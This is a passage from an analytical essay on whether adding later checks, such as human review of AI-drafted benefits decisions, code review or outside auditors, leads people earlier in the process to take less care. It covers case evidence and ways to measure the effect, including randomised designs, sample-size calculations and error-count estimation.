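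The police inspectorate later found reasons to doubt the human checks. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* reports that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match legally counts as evidence of identification. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors found a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action. These findings suggest that officials trusted the checks more than was justified, but they do not give a value for *d*.

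Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag requests for advance benefit payments that may be fraudulent. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an early analysis did not cover race, sex or sexual orientation. The DWP still had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment", citing safeguards that included a human decision in every case. We can't tell from this whether it would have tested sooner without the human check. A later DWP assessment included statistics on protected groups and concluded that there were minimal concerns.

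### How a review requirement can improve earlier work

The same department also shows how planning for human review can improve a system's design. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff receive a mixture of high-risk requests and control cases. They do not see a risk rating, and nobody tells them that the model sent the request. This blinding prevents them from simply agreeing with the model.

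Defenders of oversight rules can also point out that Article 14 is one of several duties in the AI Act. The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to test them, document how they work and reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. A developer therefore cannot lawfully use human review instead of fixing a fault it could fix. The developer also has to find out where the system fails in order to tell overseers when to distrust it.

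Green would go further and require agencies to prove that their proposed oversight works, then win public approval before they use the algorithm. Agencies that promised a human check would therefore have to do more testing. The argument for the EU rules is still based on their text, because the duties do not yet apply and nobody can compare developers' work before and after them. For most of the listed uses, developers will also judge their own compliance.

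### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

Some plans would have outsiders check AI developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to match it. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that has no legal force. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls and an outside auditor. The EU's AI Act will require an outside body to assess some biometric systems before developers sell them.

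These are all later checks on the developers' own testing, and their effect may depend on what happens to the findings. If an auditor publishes how accurate a system is, buyers can see what they are paying for. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, this restores the developer's reason to improve the system. Publication also makes being caught more embarrassing, which should strengthen the accountability effect.

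An embedded evaluator who privately reports problems for engineers to fix is more like the second reviewer who quietly corrects the clerk. Engineers might start leaving difficult tests to the evaluator, and managers might treat a favourable report as permission to release systems faster. But the evaluator could notice if the company's testing became less thorough, which an auditor who sees only the finished system could easily miss.

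It isn't clear whether any of these plans would measure how the evaluators affect how careful the companies themselves are. To measure this, a company would need to know how many problems its staff were finding before the evaluators arrived, which is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

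## What the cases share, where they differ, and whether the findings on drivers carry over

In most of these cases, nobody recorded how careful the earlier work was before the later check was added. Researchers measured that care directly for only four of the 14 rows below.

| Case | Who might relax | Later check or protection | Did anyone measure upstream care? | Finding | Best rival explanation |
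|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer cars | Drivers | Better brakes, seat belts | Yes, by speed and following distance | Some compensation for brakes, little for belts | In some studies, riskier drivers may have chosen safer cars |
| Challenger | Managers | Secondary O-ring | No | Managers dropped their objection after hearing about the ring | Pressure to launch |
| Minot | Storage crew | Four more checks before take-off | No | Several crews skipped or cut short their checks | Poor discipline and a shared false belief |
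| Canister inspection | Inspectors who went first | Imaginary partner | Yes | No significant change | The experiment was too small and short to reveal one |
| Shared monitoring | Either partner | Partner watching at the same time | Yes | Fewer checks, and 25% fewer failures found | Loafing between equals, not reliance on a later check |
| Auditing | Junior auditors | Questions from a reviewer | Yes | Often better judgements | Nobody quietly corrected their mistakes |
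| Death sentences | Jurors | A judge's final decision | Only through interviews | Jurors felt less responsible when they only advised | Differences between states |
| Factories | Workers and managers | Final inspection | No | Stories of reliance on inspectors | Poor machines and materials |
| Hospital medicines | First nurse | Second nurse | No | Staff described reduced responsibility | Haste and weak second checks |
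| Mammograms | First radiologist | Second reader or software | No | More cancers found with most checks, fewer with older software | Radiologists trusted the absence of a mark |
| Air traffic control | Controllers | Conflict alerts | Partly, from radar records | Controllers often acted before the alert | They might have acted sooner without it |
| Uber's test car | Developers and managers | Safety driver | No | Developers left emergency braking to the driver | Inexperience and fear of false alarms |
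| AI-written code | Developer who submits it | Colleague's review and tests | Only indirectly | Stable revert rate, complaints about unread code | Trust in the coding agent |
| Oversight rules | Agencies and developers | Human overseer | No | Police went back to a weaker setting while relying on human checks | Loss of leads |

The four cases with direct measurements all concern individuals. In the two that look most like reliance on a backup, Challenger and Uber's test car, nobody measured how careful the managers and engineers were. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a similar split in research on AI oversight, most of which is either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument.

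Theory cannot fill the gap. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) proves that free riding can make a system with more redundancy less reliable, but a benefits office cannot use that proof to estimate how likely this is.

### Developers, operators and first-line reviewers

Hedlund thought people would compensate only if they noticed the protection, were affected by it, had a motive to change their behavior and were free to do so. His conditions concern road users, but they can be applied to each person whose work is followed by a check.

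A developer can easily meet all four conditions. She knows about the human reviewer and may have designed the screen that person uses. The check affects her because fewer of her system's mistakes lead to complaints. She has a motive to skip testing rare kinds of claim, since she can spend that week on new features. She also has a lot of freedom because the reviewer cannot see which tests she left out, though a law or contract that says what she must test would remove some of it.

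The operator, who runs the system day to day, will also notice a new reviewer, and can now pass on incomplete files that he would once have sent back. He has a motive to do so if his managers judge him by how many claims he completes. But records of staffing and workload make him easier to control than the developer. EUROCONTROL's proposal to ignore conflict alerts when calculating capacity is one such control.

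The first-line reviewer is a less certain case. The clerk may know that a second reviewer exists, but his desk and files look the same after she starts work. He may feel relieved that his mistakes are less likely to harm a claimant, or worry that she will find them. He can skim because his manager cannot see how closely he reads.

A reviewer's motive for skimming depends on what happens to the time he saves. If he can go home when he finishes his quota, he gains from skimming much as a driver gains from arriving early. If his manager hands him another file, he saves some mental effort but no time.

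A bonus for correct final decisions rewards his care less when a second reviewer repairs most mistakes or when the system is seldom wrong, and the two effects multiply. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, the accuracy of reviewed work depends on how often the AI is wrong and how many of its errors the reviewer catches. If the system gets a share *p* of decisions wrong and the clerk catches a share *s* of those, accuracy is 1 − *p*(1 − *s*). Adding a second reviewer who catches a share *d* of what he misses raises it to

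1 − *p*(1 − *s*)(1 − *d*).

Suppose the system is wrong 10% of the time. If the clerk is the only reviewer and catches 80% of its errors instead of 70%, the share of wrong final decisions falls from 3% to 2%. Adding a second reviewer who catches 80% of the errors the clerk misses, or cutting the system's error rate to 2%, would reduce that 1-point improvement to 0.2 points. Doing both would reduce it to 0.04 points.

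### Where reviewers differ from drivers

A driver who crashes may die, whereas a clerk's mistake usually harms a claimant. A second reviewer therefore removes a reason to be careful only from clerks who were careful for the claimants' sake, so clerks are not necessarily more likely than drivers to relax.

Research on road safety supports this distinction. Vrolix's 2006 review, published by the Belgian research centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid, lists six factors that Elvik thought made drivers more likely to adapt to a safety measure. One is that they had already adapted to the danger. For example, people who slow down on a narrow road are likely to speed up when engineers widen it. Similarly, a clerk who reads difficult claims twice because nobody else will look at them is the most likely to stop when a colleague starts reviewing them too. If he reads them twice because his manager inspects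 his files, the colleague's review gives him no reason to stop.

The clerk may be more like a driver who has insurance. Economists call it moral hazard when someone takes less care because another party will bear the loss and cannot see how careful he is. Most of the harm from the clerk's skimming falls on his colleagues and the claimants, who cannot watch him read. Many insurers make the customer pay the first part of a loss. Sending a mistake back to the clerk has a similar effect, because he has to spend time correcting it.

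Drivers also get quicker feedback. A driver feels the extra speed and the stronger brakes at once, while a clerk may never learn that he missed an error. Vrolix cites several studies in which drivers compensated more for equipment that prevents crashes than for equipment that makes crashes less harmful, and Lund and O'Neill thought feedback was part of the reason. A second reviewer prevents errors from reaching claimants, as brakes prevent crashes, but the clerk cannot see her effect on an ordinary day, so he may respond to her arrival more slowly than drivers respond to stronger brakes.

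If the clerk does relax, the lack of feedback could let him go too far. Klebelsberg's model of road safety, which Vrolix also describes, separates how safe people are from how safe they feel, and predicts more danger when the feeling grows faster than the safety. A weak second check could make the clerk's sense of safety grow faster in this way. Wilde's drivers eventually learn the real accident rate and adjust, but a clerk who hears nothing about his errors has no such signal to bring him back to a target level of risk, so complete compensation would happen only by chance.

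The clerk's work has one advantage over driving in that it leaves a record. An office can keep the clerk's original decision, compare it with the corrected one and show him the difference, whereas most near-misses can't be shown to the driver who caused them.

For these reasons, an offset measured on the road should not serve as an estimate for reviewers. The drivers in Evans and Herman's acceleration experiment, for example, knew how their cars responded and decided for themselves when to go. Even on the road, one kind of equipment can produce different responses. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study in which men cycled faster with a helmet and women did not, and another in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed. Hedlund's conditions carry over to reviewers better than the numbers do, because they help identify who has the opportunity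 and motive to relax.

### What separates apparent relaxation from continued care

Four differences between the cases could explain why some people seem to relax and others do not. The evidence for them is uneven.

The cases differ in whether people learn of their own errors. Controllers see the alert and may have to explain it, and in the radar study they acted early. Nurses often hear nothing when a colleague corrects a dose, and hospital staff describe feeling less responsible. Feedback may explain this contrast, but that is only an inference, because the two jobs differ in many other ways. Feess and Sarel's experiment on judicial effort gives the idea some support. No experiment described here tested it directly by correcting the same first-line reviewers' errors quietly in one condition and returning the errors to them in another.

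Sending work back may also do little to discourage poor submissions if the errors are easy to correct. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. So reviewers were sending AI-generated code back, but submitters with a coding agent may have had little extra work to do. The same paper reports that developers at Google used edits generated by machine learning to deal with 7.5% of reviewers' comments. Such edits save effort, but they also weaken the penalty for submitting poor work.

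**Whether individual work is visible.** Experimenters have varied this factor directly, and it has the best support. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, the loss of effort disappeared when partners expected individual feedback. Conte and Jacobs varied whether they could identify each person's work in a chain of checks, and found that accountability increased accuracy and the time people spent on the task. Bertović cites a 1992 workplace study by George that also linked loafing to how visible people's work was.

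Visibility cannot be the whole explanation, since Bertović's inspectors worked anonymously and still did not relax. A signature also does little unless people expect somebody to compare it with the work. The navigator at Minot signed for 12 missiles after inspecting six, and Deming's inspectors signed for parts they had not examined.

**Belief that the later check is strong**

Experiments by Conte and Jacobs and by Marold varied this belief, and in both, people were more careful when they doubted the other checker. But only some of Conte and Jacobs's participants went first, and Marold's partners worked at the same time, so the effect of belief on someone who only goes first is partly an inference. For the Challenger and *Caldwell* cases, the effect is entirely an inference.

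Experience can override what people hear about a colleague. Bertović's second checkers ignored the claim that the first inspector was an expert once they had seen his mistakes. But a clerk who never sees the second reviewer's work can't learn this way, so he could keep trusting a weak check for years.

**Whether output targets reward saved time.** No experiment described here varied whether targets rewarded saved time for people who expected a later check. Bertović told her inspectors in both conditions that speed counted. At the company that set out to double its output, the target took effect for everyone on the same date, so He and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of other company-wide changes. Output hardly changed on that date. It rose by about 12% when each developer began using AI and continued to grow as they gained experience.

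The strain there showed most clearly in the later check, because reviewers had many more changes to read. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers who used AI to help with reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up. Targets may well make submitters careless too, but this evidence is about reviewers with too much to read.

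### How an organisation can relax when its staff do not

An organisation can reduce the care a task receives without anyone trying less hard. Suppose the benefits office appoints a second reviewer and then cuts the clerk's time from ten minutes a claim to six, so that his error rate rises from 2% to 4%. He may still concentrate as well as before. An experiment that gave people the same time with and without a later check would not detect this effect, because the extra errors come from the cut in time.

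The office also has more to gain than the clerk. Saving four minutes on each of 10,000 claims frees about 667 hours of work. Because a manager makes the decision once for everyone, one person's confidence in the second reviewer affects every claim.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes how such changes accumulate. Workers look for easier ways to do their jobs and managers look for cheaper ones, so an organisation drifts towards the limit of what is safe. He says his research group often found that people adapted to local safety improvements in unexpected ways that offset the benefit. He bases this on long experience of studying industrial safety, but does not give a figure for the offset.

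His example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people decided on the ship's equipment, its cargo, the number of passengers, the timetable and the docking procedure. Each was trying to save money in their own area, and none could see how much the ship's safety depended on the others' decisions. According to the Psych Safety website's summary of his paper, *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, backups make the drift harder to notice because breaking one rule usually has no visible effect.

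But competition and tiredness can cause this drift even where there is no later check. The drift counts as upstream relaxation only if managers accepted it because they expected the check to catch the resulting errors. Rasmussen's account is therefore also a rival explanation for many cases in which an organisation seems to have relied on a backup.

Watson and Sides note that companies in high-hazard industries may formally count human checks in a safety case, the document in which a company argues that its plant is safe enough to run. If the company assumes that a second person will catch 90% of errors, it may be able to justify having fewer other protections, even if all its workers stay careful. Unlike a clerk's private belief about his colleague, this assumption is written down, so a regulator can read and question it.

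Decisions made above the inspectors at a nuclear plant can remove a precaution even while the inspectors work as carefully as before. Bertović explains that German standards require two independent manual ultrasonic tests of certain critical components, but that plants collect the data only once when machines do the scanning. The stated reasons are that a second scan would expose inspectors to more radiation and that the authority was present when the equipment qualified for use. This is not upstream relaxation, because the second reason is trust in an earlier check.

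*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats human oversight primarily as a problem of organisational design, and only secondarily as one of screens and controls. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) starts earlier, with the design of the system itself. It agrees with the sociologist Charles Perrow that redundancy encourages risk-taking, but objects that redundancy is the only engineering method of improving safety he considers. A company that simplifies a system so that fewer errors can occur does not have to rely on another person to catch them.

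The best evidence that organisations rely on later checks is what they have said about their own decisions. Uber said it expected the operator to brake, and Thiokol's written recommendation to launch mentioned the secondary ring. Stated reasons are more useful than the mere fact that a check was in place when an accident happened, but managers may cite a check to defend a choice they made for money or speed.

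## How to measure whether a later check makes earlier work worse

To find out whether the benefits clerk has become less careful, an office has to count the errors in the work he submits to the second reviewer. It must save each decision before she changes it and have someone else judge whether it was right. The final decisions can't be used to measure his care because they include her corrections. If the computer system overwrites his version with the corrected one, the evidence is lost.

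The office also needs to know how careful he would have been without a second reviewer. The designs below differ mainly in how they estimate this.

### Errors that were always there

The most common mistake is to assume that a new check caused the errors it uncovered. Suppose the clerk decides 10,000 claims a year and gets 200 wrong. Before the second reviewer arrives, claimants' complaints reveal 50 of these errors. Afterwards, the reviewer finds 160, and complaints reveal 10 of the remaining 40. Recorded errors rise from 50 to 170, although the clerk is as careful as before.

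Hospitals know this problem as surveillance bias. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rating hospital quality means asking the right questions* (2011) recounts that Maryland regulators asked the hospital why it had the state's highest rate of deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. Hospital officials concluded that they were probably finding more clots because they looked for them more often.

Jin and Lee (2014) state the difficulty formally for restaurant inspections in Florida in *A Tale of Repetition*. The number of recorded violations is the number of actual violations multiplied by the share that inspectors detect, and the records show only the product. Better equipment alone can raise the recorded number. Lee and Jin report in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* that inspectors detected 11% more violations after the state gave them a handheld device that reminded them what to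 look for.

A change of inspector can also affect how many violations are recorded. Jin and Lee found that inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than returning inspectors. After allowing for differences in inspectors' standards, they put the gap at 13 to 18% and attributed it mainly to closer attention on a first visit. If a benefits office replaced its second reviewer, the clerk's recorded errors could likewise jump.

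The records can also hide a real decline. If the clerk's error rate doubles from 2% to 4% while the share his reviewer catches halves from 80% to 40%, she records errors in 1.6% of decisions both times. The office can avoid both mistakes by having independent referees check a mixture of old and new decisions with the dates removed, so that they check each one equally carefully.

### Telling some workers about the check

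An office can tell a random half of its clerks that someone will review their decisions, then compare the errors the two halves submit. With enough clerks, random assignment should keep other differences between the groups small. Bertović ran this kind of experiment in the laboratory with an imaginary partner. In a workplace the reviewer has to be real, because clerks would eventually notice that nobody was correcting anything.

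*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment of this kind in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads. After the villages received their funding but before work began, Olken told a randomly chosen group of them that government auditors would examine their project. This raised the chance of an audit from about 4% to 100%. When the roads were complete, a separate team of engineers dug samples from them, checked local prices and wages, and estimated what each road had cost. The share of reported spending that they could not account for was about eight percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit.

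The result supports the accountability effect, since auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. The engineers were essential because audit reports could not have provided the comparison. The auditors mostly reported procedural faults, and few of the other villages were audited.

Olken assigned audits to whole subdistricts because officials might expect auditors visiting the next village to come to theirs too. Clerks who share a room could influence one another in a similar way. He also found that officials who expected an audit gave more of the project's jobs to relatives, so a study that measures only one kind of lapse can miss another that replaces it.

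The villagers were an earlier check on the officials, who had to explain their spending at public meetings. Olken had separately chosen some villages at random to receive hundreds of invitations to these meetings, some with anonymous comment forms. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed his data in *Monitoring Corruption* to see whether the invitations worked as well when an audit was due.

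| Average share of spending missing | No announced audit | Announced audit |
|---|---|---|
| No extra invitations | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations sent through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |

The invitations reduced missing spending by about nine percentage points where no audit had been announced, but made almost no difference where one had. Villagers were also less likely to attend, speak or raise problems where an audit was due. In the version Gonzalez and colleagues published in 2025, the effect of villagers' monitoring was more than 90% smaller in audited villages.

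This looks a lot like upstream relaxation, with the people closest to the work watching it less because professionals would examine it. But the audits may have left less theft for villagers to prevent. The auditors also made their first visit one to four months after construction started, so some villagers may have been responding to the findings rather than to the prospect of an audit. The researchers warn that the sample was small for this comparison.

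The design depends on people knowing which condition they are in. Dunn and Glidden (2015), in *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis*, explain why the usual drug trial cannot measure risk compensation among people taking medicine to prevent HIV. Participants do not know whether they have the drug or a placebo, so they cannot respond to being protected. A trial of review would fail for the same reason if clerks did not know whether anyone would review their work.

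PROUD, an HIV trial that Dunn and Glidden describe, avoided this by openly giving the drug to 275 people at once and to 269 others a year later. During that year, doctors diagnosed bacterial sexually transmitted infections in 57% of the first group and 50% of the second. The evidence of a difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for how often they had screened each person, so the higher percentage doesn't establish that protected people took more risks. More screening can find more infections, and the researchers could adjust for this only because they had recorded the number of screenings.

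An office that already reviews everything can test whether confidence in a check makes people careless without removing the check from anyone. It could tell a random half of its clerks what share of their errors the second reviewer catches. *Learning That Circumcision Is Protective against HIV* similarly recommends that health researchers randomise the information people receive about their protection.

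### Different sites on different dates

If managers cannot treat clerks in one office differently, they can add the second reviewer at different offices on different dates. Suppose the North office gets a second reviewer in June and the South office does not. North's error rate at submission rises from 2.0% to 3.0%, while South's rises from 2.2% to 2.6%. The estimated effect of the reviewer is North's rise of 1.0 points minus South's rise of 0.4 points, or 0.6 points.

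This assumes that North would otherwise have followed the same trend as South. The assumption fails if managers chose North because its work was already getting worse. If they chose it after one unusually bad month, its error rate would probably have fallen anyway, which could hide the fact that clerks had become less careful. A new version of the AI system might also reach one site first, or clerks in South might change their habits because they know the check will be added there later.

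Several months of saved decisions from before the change would show whether the quality of work at the two sites had been rising and falling together. Drawing lots to decide which site adds the check first keeps managers from choosing the order, but with only two sites, the departure of one good supervisor could still account for the result. The office would need many sites for such accidents to average out.

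### Removing the check from some decisions

An office that already has a second reviewer can remove her from a random selection of claims and tell the clerk, as he opens each file, whether his decision will be final. It can then compare his errors on claims she reviews with his errors on claims she doesn't. Because this compares each clerk with himself, differences in skill between clerks cancel out.

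This design shows how a clerk responds from one file to the next, which may differ from how he would respond to losing the reviewer altogether. He might take time from the reviewed claims and spend it on the unreviewed ones, making the gap larger than any overall loss of care. Or he might be unable to change his habits from file to file, which would make the gap too small. Telling him that the reviewer will read 100% of his decisions in some months and 20% in others gives him more time to change his habits.

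Removing the check from some claims without telling the clerk measures only how many errors the reviewer stops at the clerk's current level of care, because he works the same way on every claim. Suppose 3% of unreviewed decisions and 0.6% of reviewed ones are wrong, an apparent reduction of 2.4 percentage points. If the clerk would get only 2% wrong when he knows no one will review his work, the reviewer's real benefit is 1.4 points. As in the mammography studies, the baseline already includes any errors caused by the clerk relaxing, so this comparison alone would overstate the check's benefit.

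### Planted errors and activity logs

Referees can disagree about whether a real decision was wrong. To avoid this, the office can put invented claims with known faults into the clerk's queue and count how many faults he corrects. The faults should be copies of mistakes the AI system has made. If they are too obvious, even a careless clerk will find them, and if they are too common, he may become more careful than usual.

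The office also needs some drafts it knows are right, so that it can tell careful correction from indiscriminate changes. Olken took a similar precaution by building several test roads where he knew nobody had stolen anything. He measured how much material disappeared in ordinary construction, then adjusted his measure of missing spending so that such a road would score zero.

Planted errors only test people who examine drafts. They show nothing about whether the developers have let the system get worse.

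The office can use activity logs to see which part of the work changed, recording how long a file stays open, which documents the clerk opens and whether he recalculates the payment. But similar logs don't prove equal attention. Students who checked circuit boards after a robot had inspected them spent as long on each board as students working alone and still missed more defects. A clerk may also spend less time on a file because he has better tools, and one who knows that his clicks are recorded may open documents without reading them.

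Asking people how careful they are is weaker still. *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers* describes a randomised trial in Dakar, which found that HIV-prevention medicine did not increase unprotected sex. But the researchers had no biological measure to check participants' answers against.

### Workload, case mix and being watched

Managers may give harder claims to clerks whose work will be reviewed, because they think the reviewer makes this safe. Those clerks will then make more errors even if they try just as hard. Assigning claims at random prevents this. If that is impossible, the study can compare claims of the same type, though clerks may still disagree about which type a difficult claim belongs to.

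Managers may cut the clerk's time because of the check. Researchers should hold his time constant if they want to measure only how the check affects his own care. To measure the effect on the whole organisation, they should randomise entire sites, let managers set the workload as they normally would, and record what the managers do.

People can become more careful when they know they are being watched, as the experienced inspectors in Gaal's study did. Olken's team gave the same introduction in every village, including those without an announced audit, so that all the officials knew about the study. That awareness therefore shouldn't create a false difference between groups, but it could still hide a real one by making everyone careful. Decisions saved before the announcement show how much being watched changed behavior.

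*Do Women Using Long-Acting Reversible Contraception Reduce Condom Use?* considers another solution for medical samples, which is to wait until the last visit to ask for consent to test them. An office could similarly save decisions routinely and ask clerks afterwards whether researchers may use them. Clerks who refused might be the careless ones, so the office would have to report how many refused.

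### When a missing check could kill someone

The same paper says that researchers cannot ethically withhold contraception, even briefly, where it is part of normal care. In places where women would not otherwise have it, the paper suggests giving one group access later. Even a delay harms people if the protection works. In PROUD, among people who did not have HIV when they joined, 20 in the deferred group became infected, compared with 3 in the group that got the drug at once.

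A hospital should not withdraw a second check on a dangerous medicine just to see whether the first nurse becomes more careful. Doubt about how well these checks work makes the decision harder, because the check may protect few patients, but nobody can be sure of that in advance. The hospital can instead keep the check, record the first nurse's work before it, and vary what nurses know about the check's strength, or it can withhold the check only in a simulation.

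A hospital could also have a hidden safety team intercept dangerous doses from nurses who think nobody will check their work. This protects patients but deceives the nurses. If the hospital tells the nurses about the team, they know there is a later check, which weakens the comparison.

### How many decisions a study needs

Errors are rare, so small studies tell us little. Let *p*₁ be the error rate without the check and *p*₂ the rate with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, each group needs about

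7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

decisions. The figure 7.85 comes from the chosen power and risk of a false alarm. For a rise from 2% to 3%, the answer is about 3,800 decisions per group.

This treats every decision as separate evidence, but a careless clerk makes mistakes on many claims. The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in errors that comes from lasting differences between workers. If it is 0.02 and each worker contributes *m* decisions, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.02.

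| Decisions from each worker | Multiplier | Decisions per group | Workers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| 20 | 1.38 | 5,300 | 264 |
| 100 | 2.98 | 11,400 | 114 |
| 1,000 | 20.98 | 80,200 | 80 |

With 100 decisions from each worker, the study needs about 11,400 decisions per group, or about 114 workers. Collecting more decisions from the same people soon stops helping, and with fewer than about 76 workers per group, no number of decisions would be enough. An office with 20 clerks could have each clerk work under both conditions, or accept that it can detect only a much larger change.

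Planting errors requires far fewer cases because no one has to read thousands of correct drafts. Suppose 10% of the AI's drafts are wrong. If 2% are still wrong after the clerks review them, the clerks missed a fifth of the errors. If 3% are still wrong, they missed three-tenths. Detecting that difference with planted errors takes only about 290 of them per group, before allowing for differences between workers.

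### Errors that nobody finds

Referees miss errors too, but two of them can estimate how many. Both must examine the same saved decisions without seeing each other's results. Suppose the first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The first referee found 24 of the second's 30, or 80%. If 80% is also the first referee's success rate for errors in general, the 40 errors are 80% of the total, which must be 50:

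40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

Together they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 errors, so they missed about 4. Biologists use this method, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, to count animals by catching, marking and recapturing them. According to *Context Engineering* (2026), Eick and colleagues applied it to software inspections.

The estimate is too low when some errors are hard for both referees to spot. If the decisions also contain 20 errors that rest on forged documents good enough to fool anyone, the referees' lists don't change and the estimate is still 50. But the true total is 70, and the referees have missed 24.

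The estimate can be too low even when every error can be found, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose 50 errors are easy, with each referee finding 90% of them, and 50 are hard, with each finding 10%. Each referee then finds 50 errors, and 41 of those are found by both. Multiplying the two referees' totals and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of 61 errors, when there are 100. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* gives the same reason for doubting that two inspections with a 90% success rate will together find 99% of defects.

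The opposite happens when referees are good at different things. If one notices only arithmetic mistakes and the other only missing documents, their lists barely overlap and the estimate is much too high. If the lists don't overlap at all, the formula gives no answer.

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes more elaborate models that can help by allowing for differences between errors, between checkers or both. But these models need more data, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors. When hard errors are likely, an estimate from only two inspectors is best read as a rough lower limit.

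An office cannot apply the simple formula to its clerk and second reviewer, because the reviewer sees the draft after the clerk has corrected it and their lists of errors never overlap. *Sequential Defect Removal Sampling* offers a method for inspectors who work in turn and mark or correct what they find. A basic version assumes that both inspectors catch the same share of the errors left when they start. If a draft has 50 errors and the first inspector finds 40, then the second finds 6 of the remaining 10, this version estimates the total as 40² / (40 − 6), or about 47. The estimate is too low because the second inspector caught a smaller share than the first.

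Errors that referees miss distort a comparison between two groups of clerks less than they distort each group's measured error rate. If referees find 92% of the errors in both groups, true rates of 2% and 3% appear as 1.84% and 2.76%, and the second is still 50% higher than the first. The comparison becomes inaccurate if the groups make different kinds of error. Clerks who skim probably leave more mistakes that are easy to spot, and referees find those more often, so the study could exaggerate how much less careful those clerks have become.

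### A study of human review over an AI system

Suppose a national benefits agency uses AI to draft decisions, which clerks correct and send out. It plans to add second reviewers but can't train enough of them to start everywhere at once. Some clerks would have to wait anyway, so a delayed start is fairer. The following study would need 390 clerks.

1. For three months before the change, the agency saves the AI's draft, the clerk's submission and the final decision for every claim. It tells all the clerks that researchers will examine a sample and that managers will not see individual results.
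2. It excludes claims where a mistake could leave someone without food, housing or urgent care. A second person reviews all of these from the first day.
3. It divides the clerks at random into three groups of 130, balanced by site and earlier error rate. The first group has no second reviewer for six months. The second has a reviewer who corrects mistakes without telling the clerk. The third has one who sends mistakes back for the clerk to correct.
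4. It tells each clerk truthfully which arrangement applies. All three groups use the same version of the AI, receive claims at random and have the same time and targets.
5. From the fifth and sixth months, researchers draw 100 saved submissions per clerk at random. A referee judges each one without knowing the clerk, the group or the final decision. A second referee independently judges a fifth of them, and a third person settles disagreements.
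6. Clerks also receive ten invented claims with planted faults during these two months, having heard at the start that some claims would be tests. The computer logs the time and checking steps for all claims.
7. The agency promptly corrects any real decision that a referee finds to be wrong. An independent committee can end the delay if the first group's errors are doing serious harm.

The main comparison is between the first two groups' error rates at submission. It needs 114 clerks in each group, so starting with 130 allows for about one in eight leaving. The researchers should choose this comparison before seeing any results and publish the range of effects that fits the data, even if the difference is not statistically significant. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether returning mistakes to clerks keeps them careful.

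The referees would make up to 46,800 judgements. At ten minutes each, that is 7,800 hours, the largest part of the study's work. Waiting until the fifth month is worthwhile because it gives clerks time to learn how much the reviewer corrects. Clerks will also talk to one another, which could make the groups more alike. Randomising whole offices would reduce this problem but require more clerks.

Researchers can then calculate the offset, which is the share of the second review's expected benefit that is lost because the earlier work got worse. Suppose 2% of submissions are wrong in the first group and 3% in the second. If the reviewers catch 80% of errors, the error rate falls by 1.4 percentage points instead of 1.6, an offset of only 12.5%. If they catch 30%, 2.1% of submissions are still wrong after review, so claimants are slightly worse off than with no second reviewer.

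Comparing the three groups cannot show whether the developers have become less careful, because all three use the same AI. To measure that, the agency should keep 4,000 old claims with settled answers hidden from the developers, and test every new version on them for a year before and a year after it announces the reviewers. That many claims is enough to detect a rise in faulty drafts from 10% to 12%. The agency should also record which known faults the developers leave in each release and why. A deadline or a change of staff could still explain a decline in one team's work, so if the agency buys systems from several developers, it can tell them about the reviewers on different dates, chosen at random.

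After six months, the first group also gets second reviewers, who quietly correct mistakes. The researchers repeat the measurements five months later. If the reviewers caused the difference between the first two groups, the first group's error rate should rise towards the second group's.
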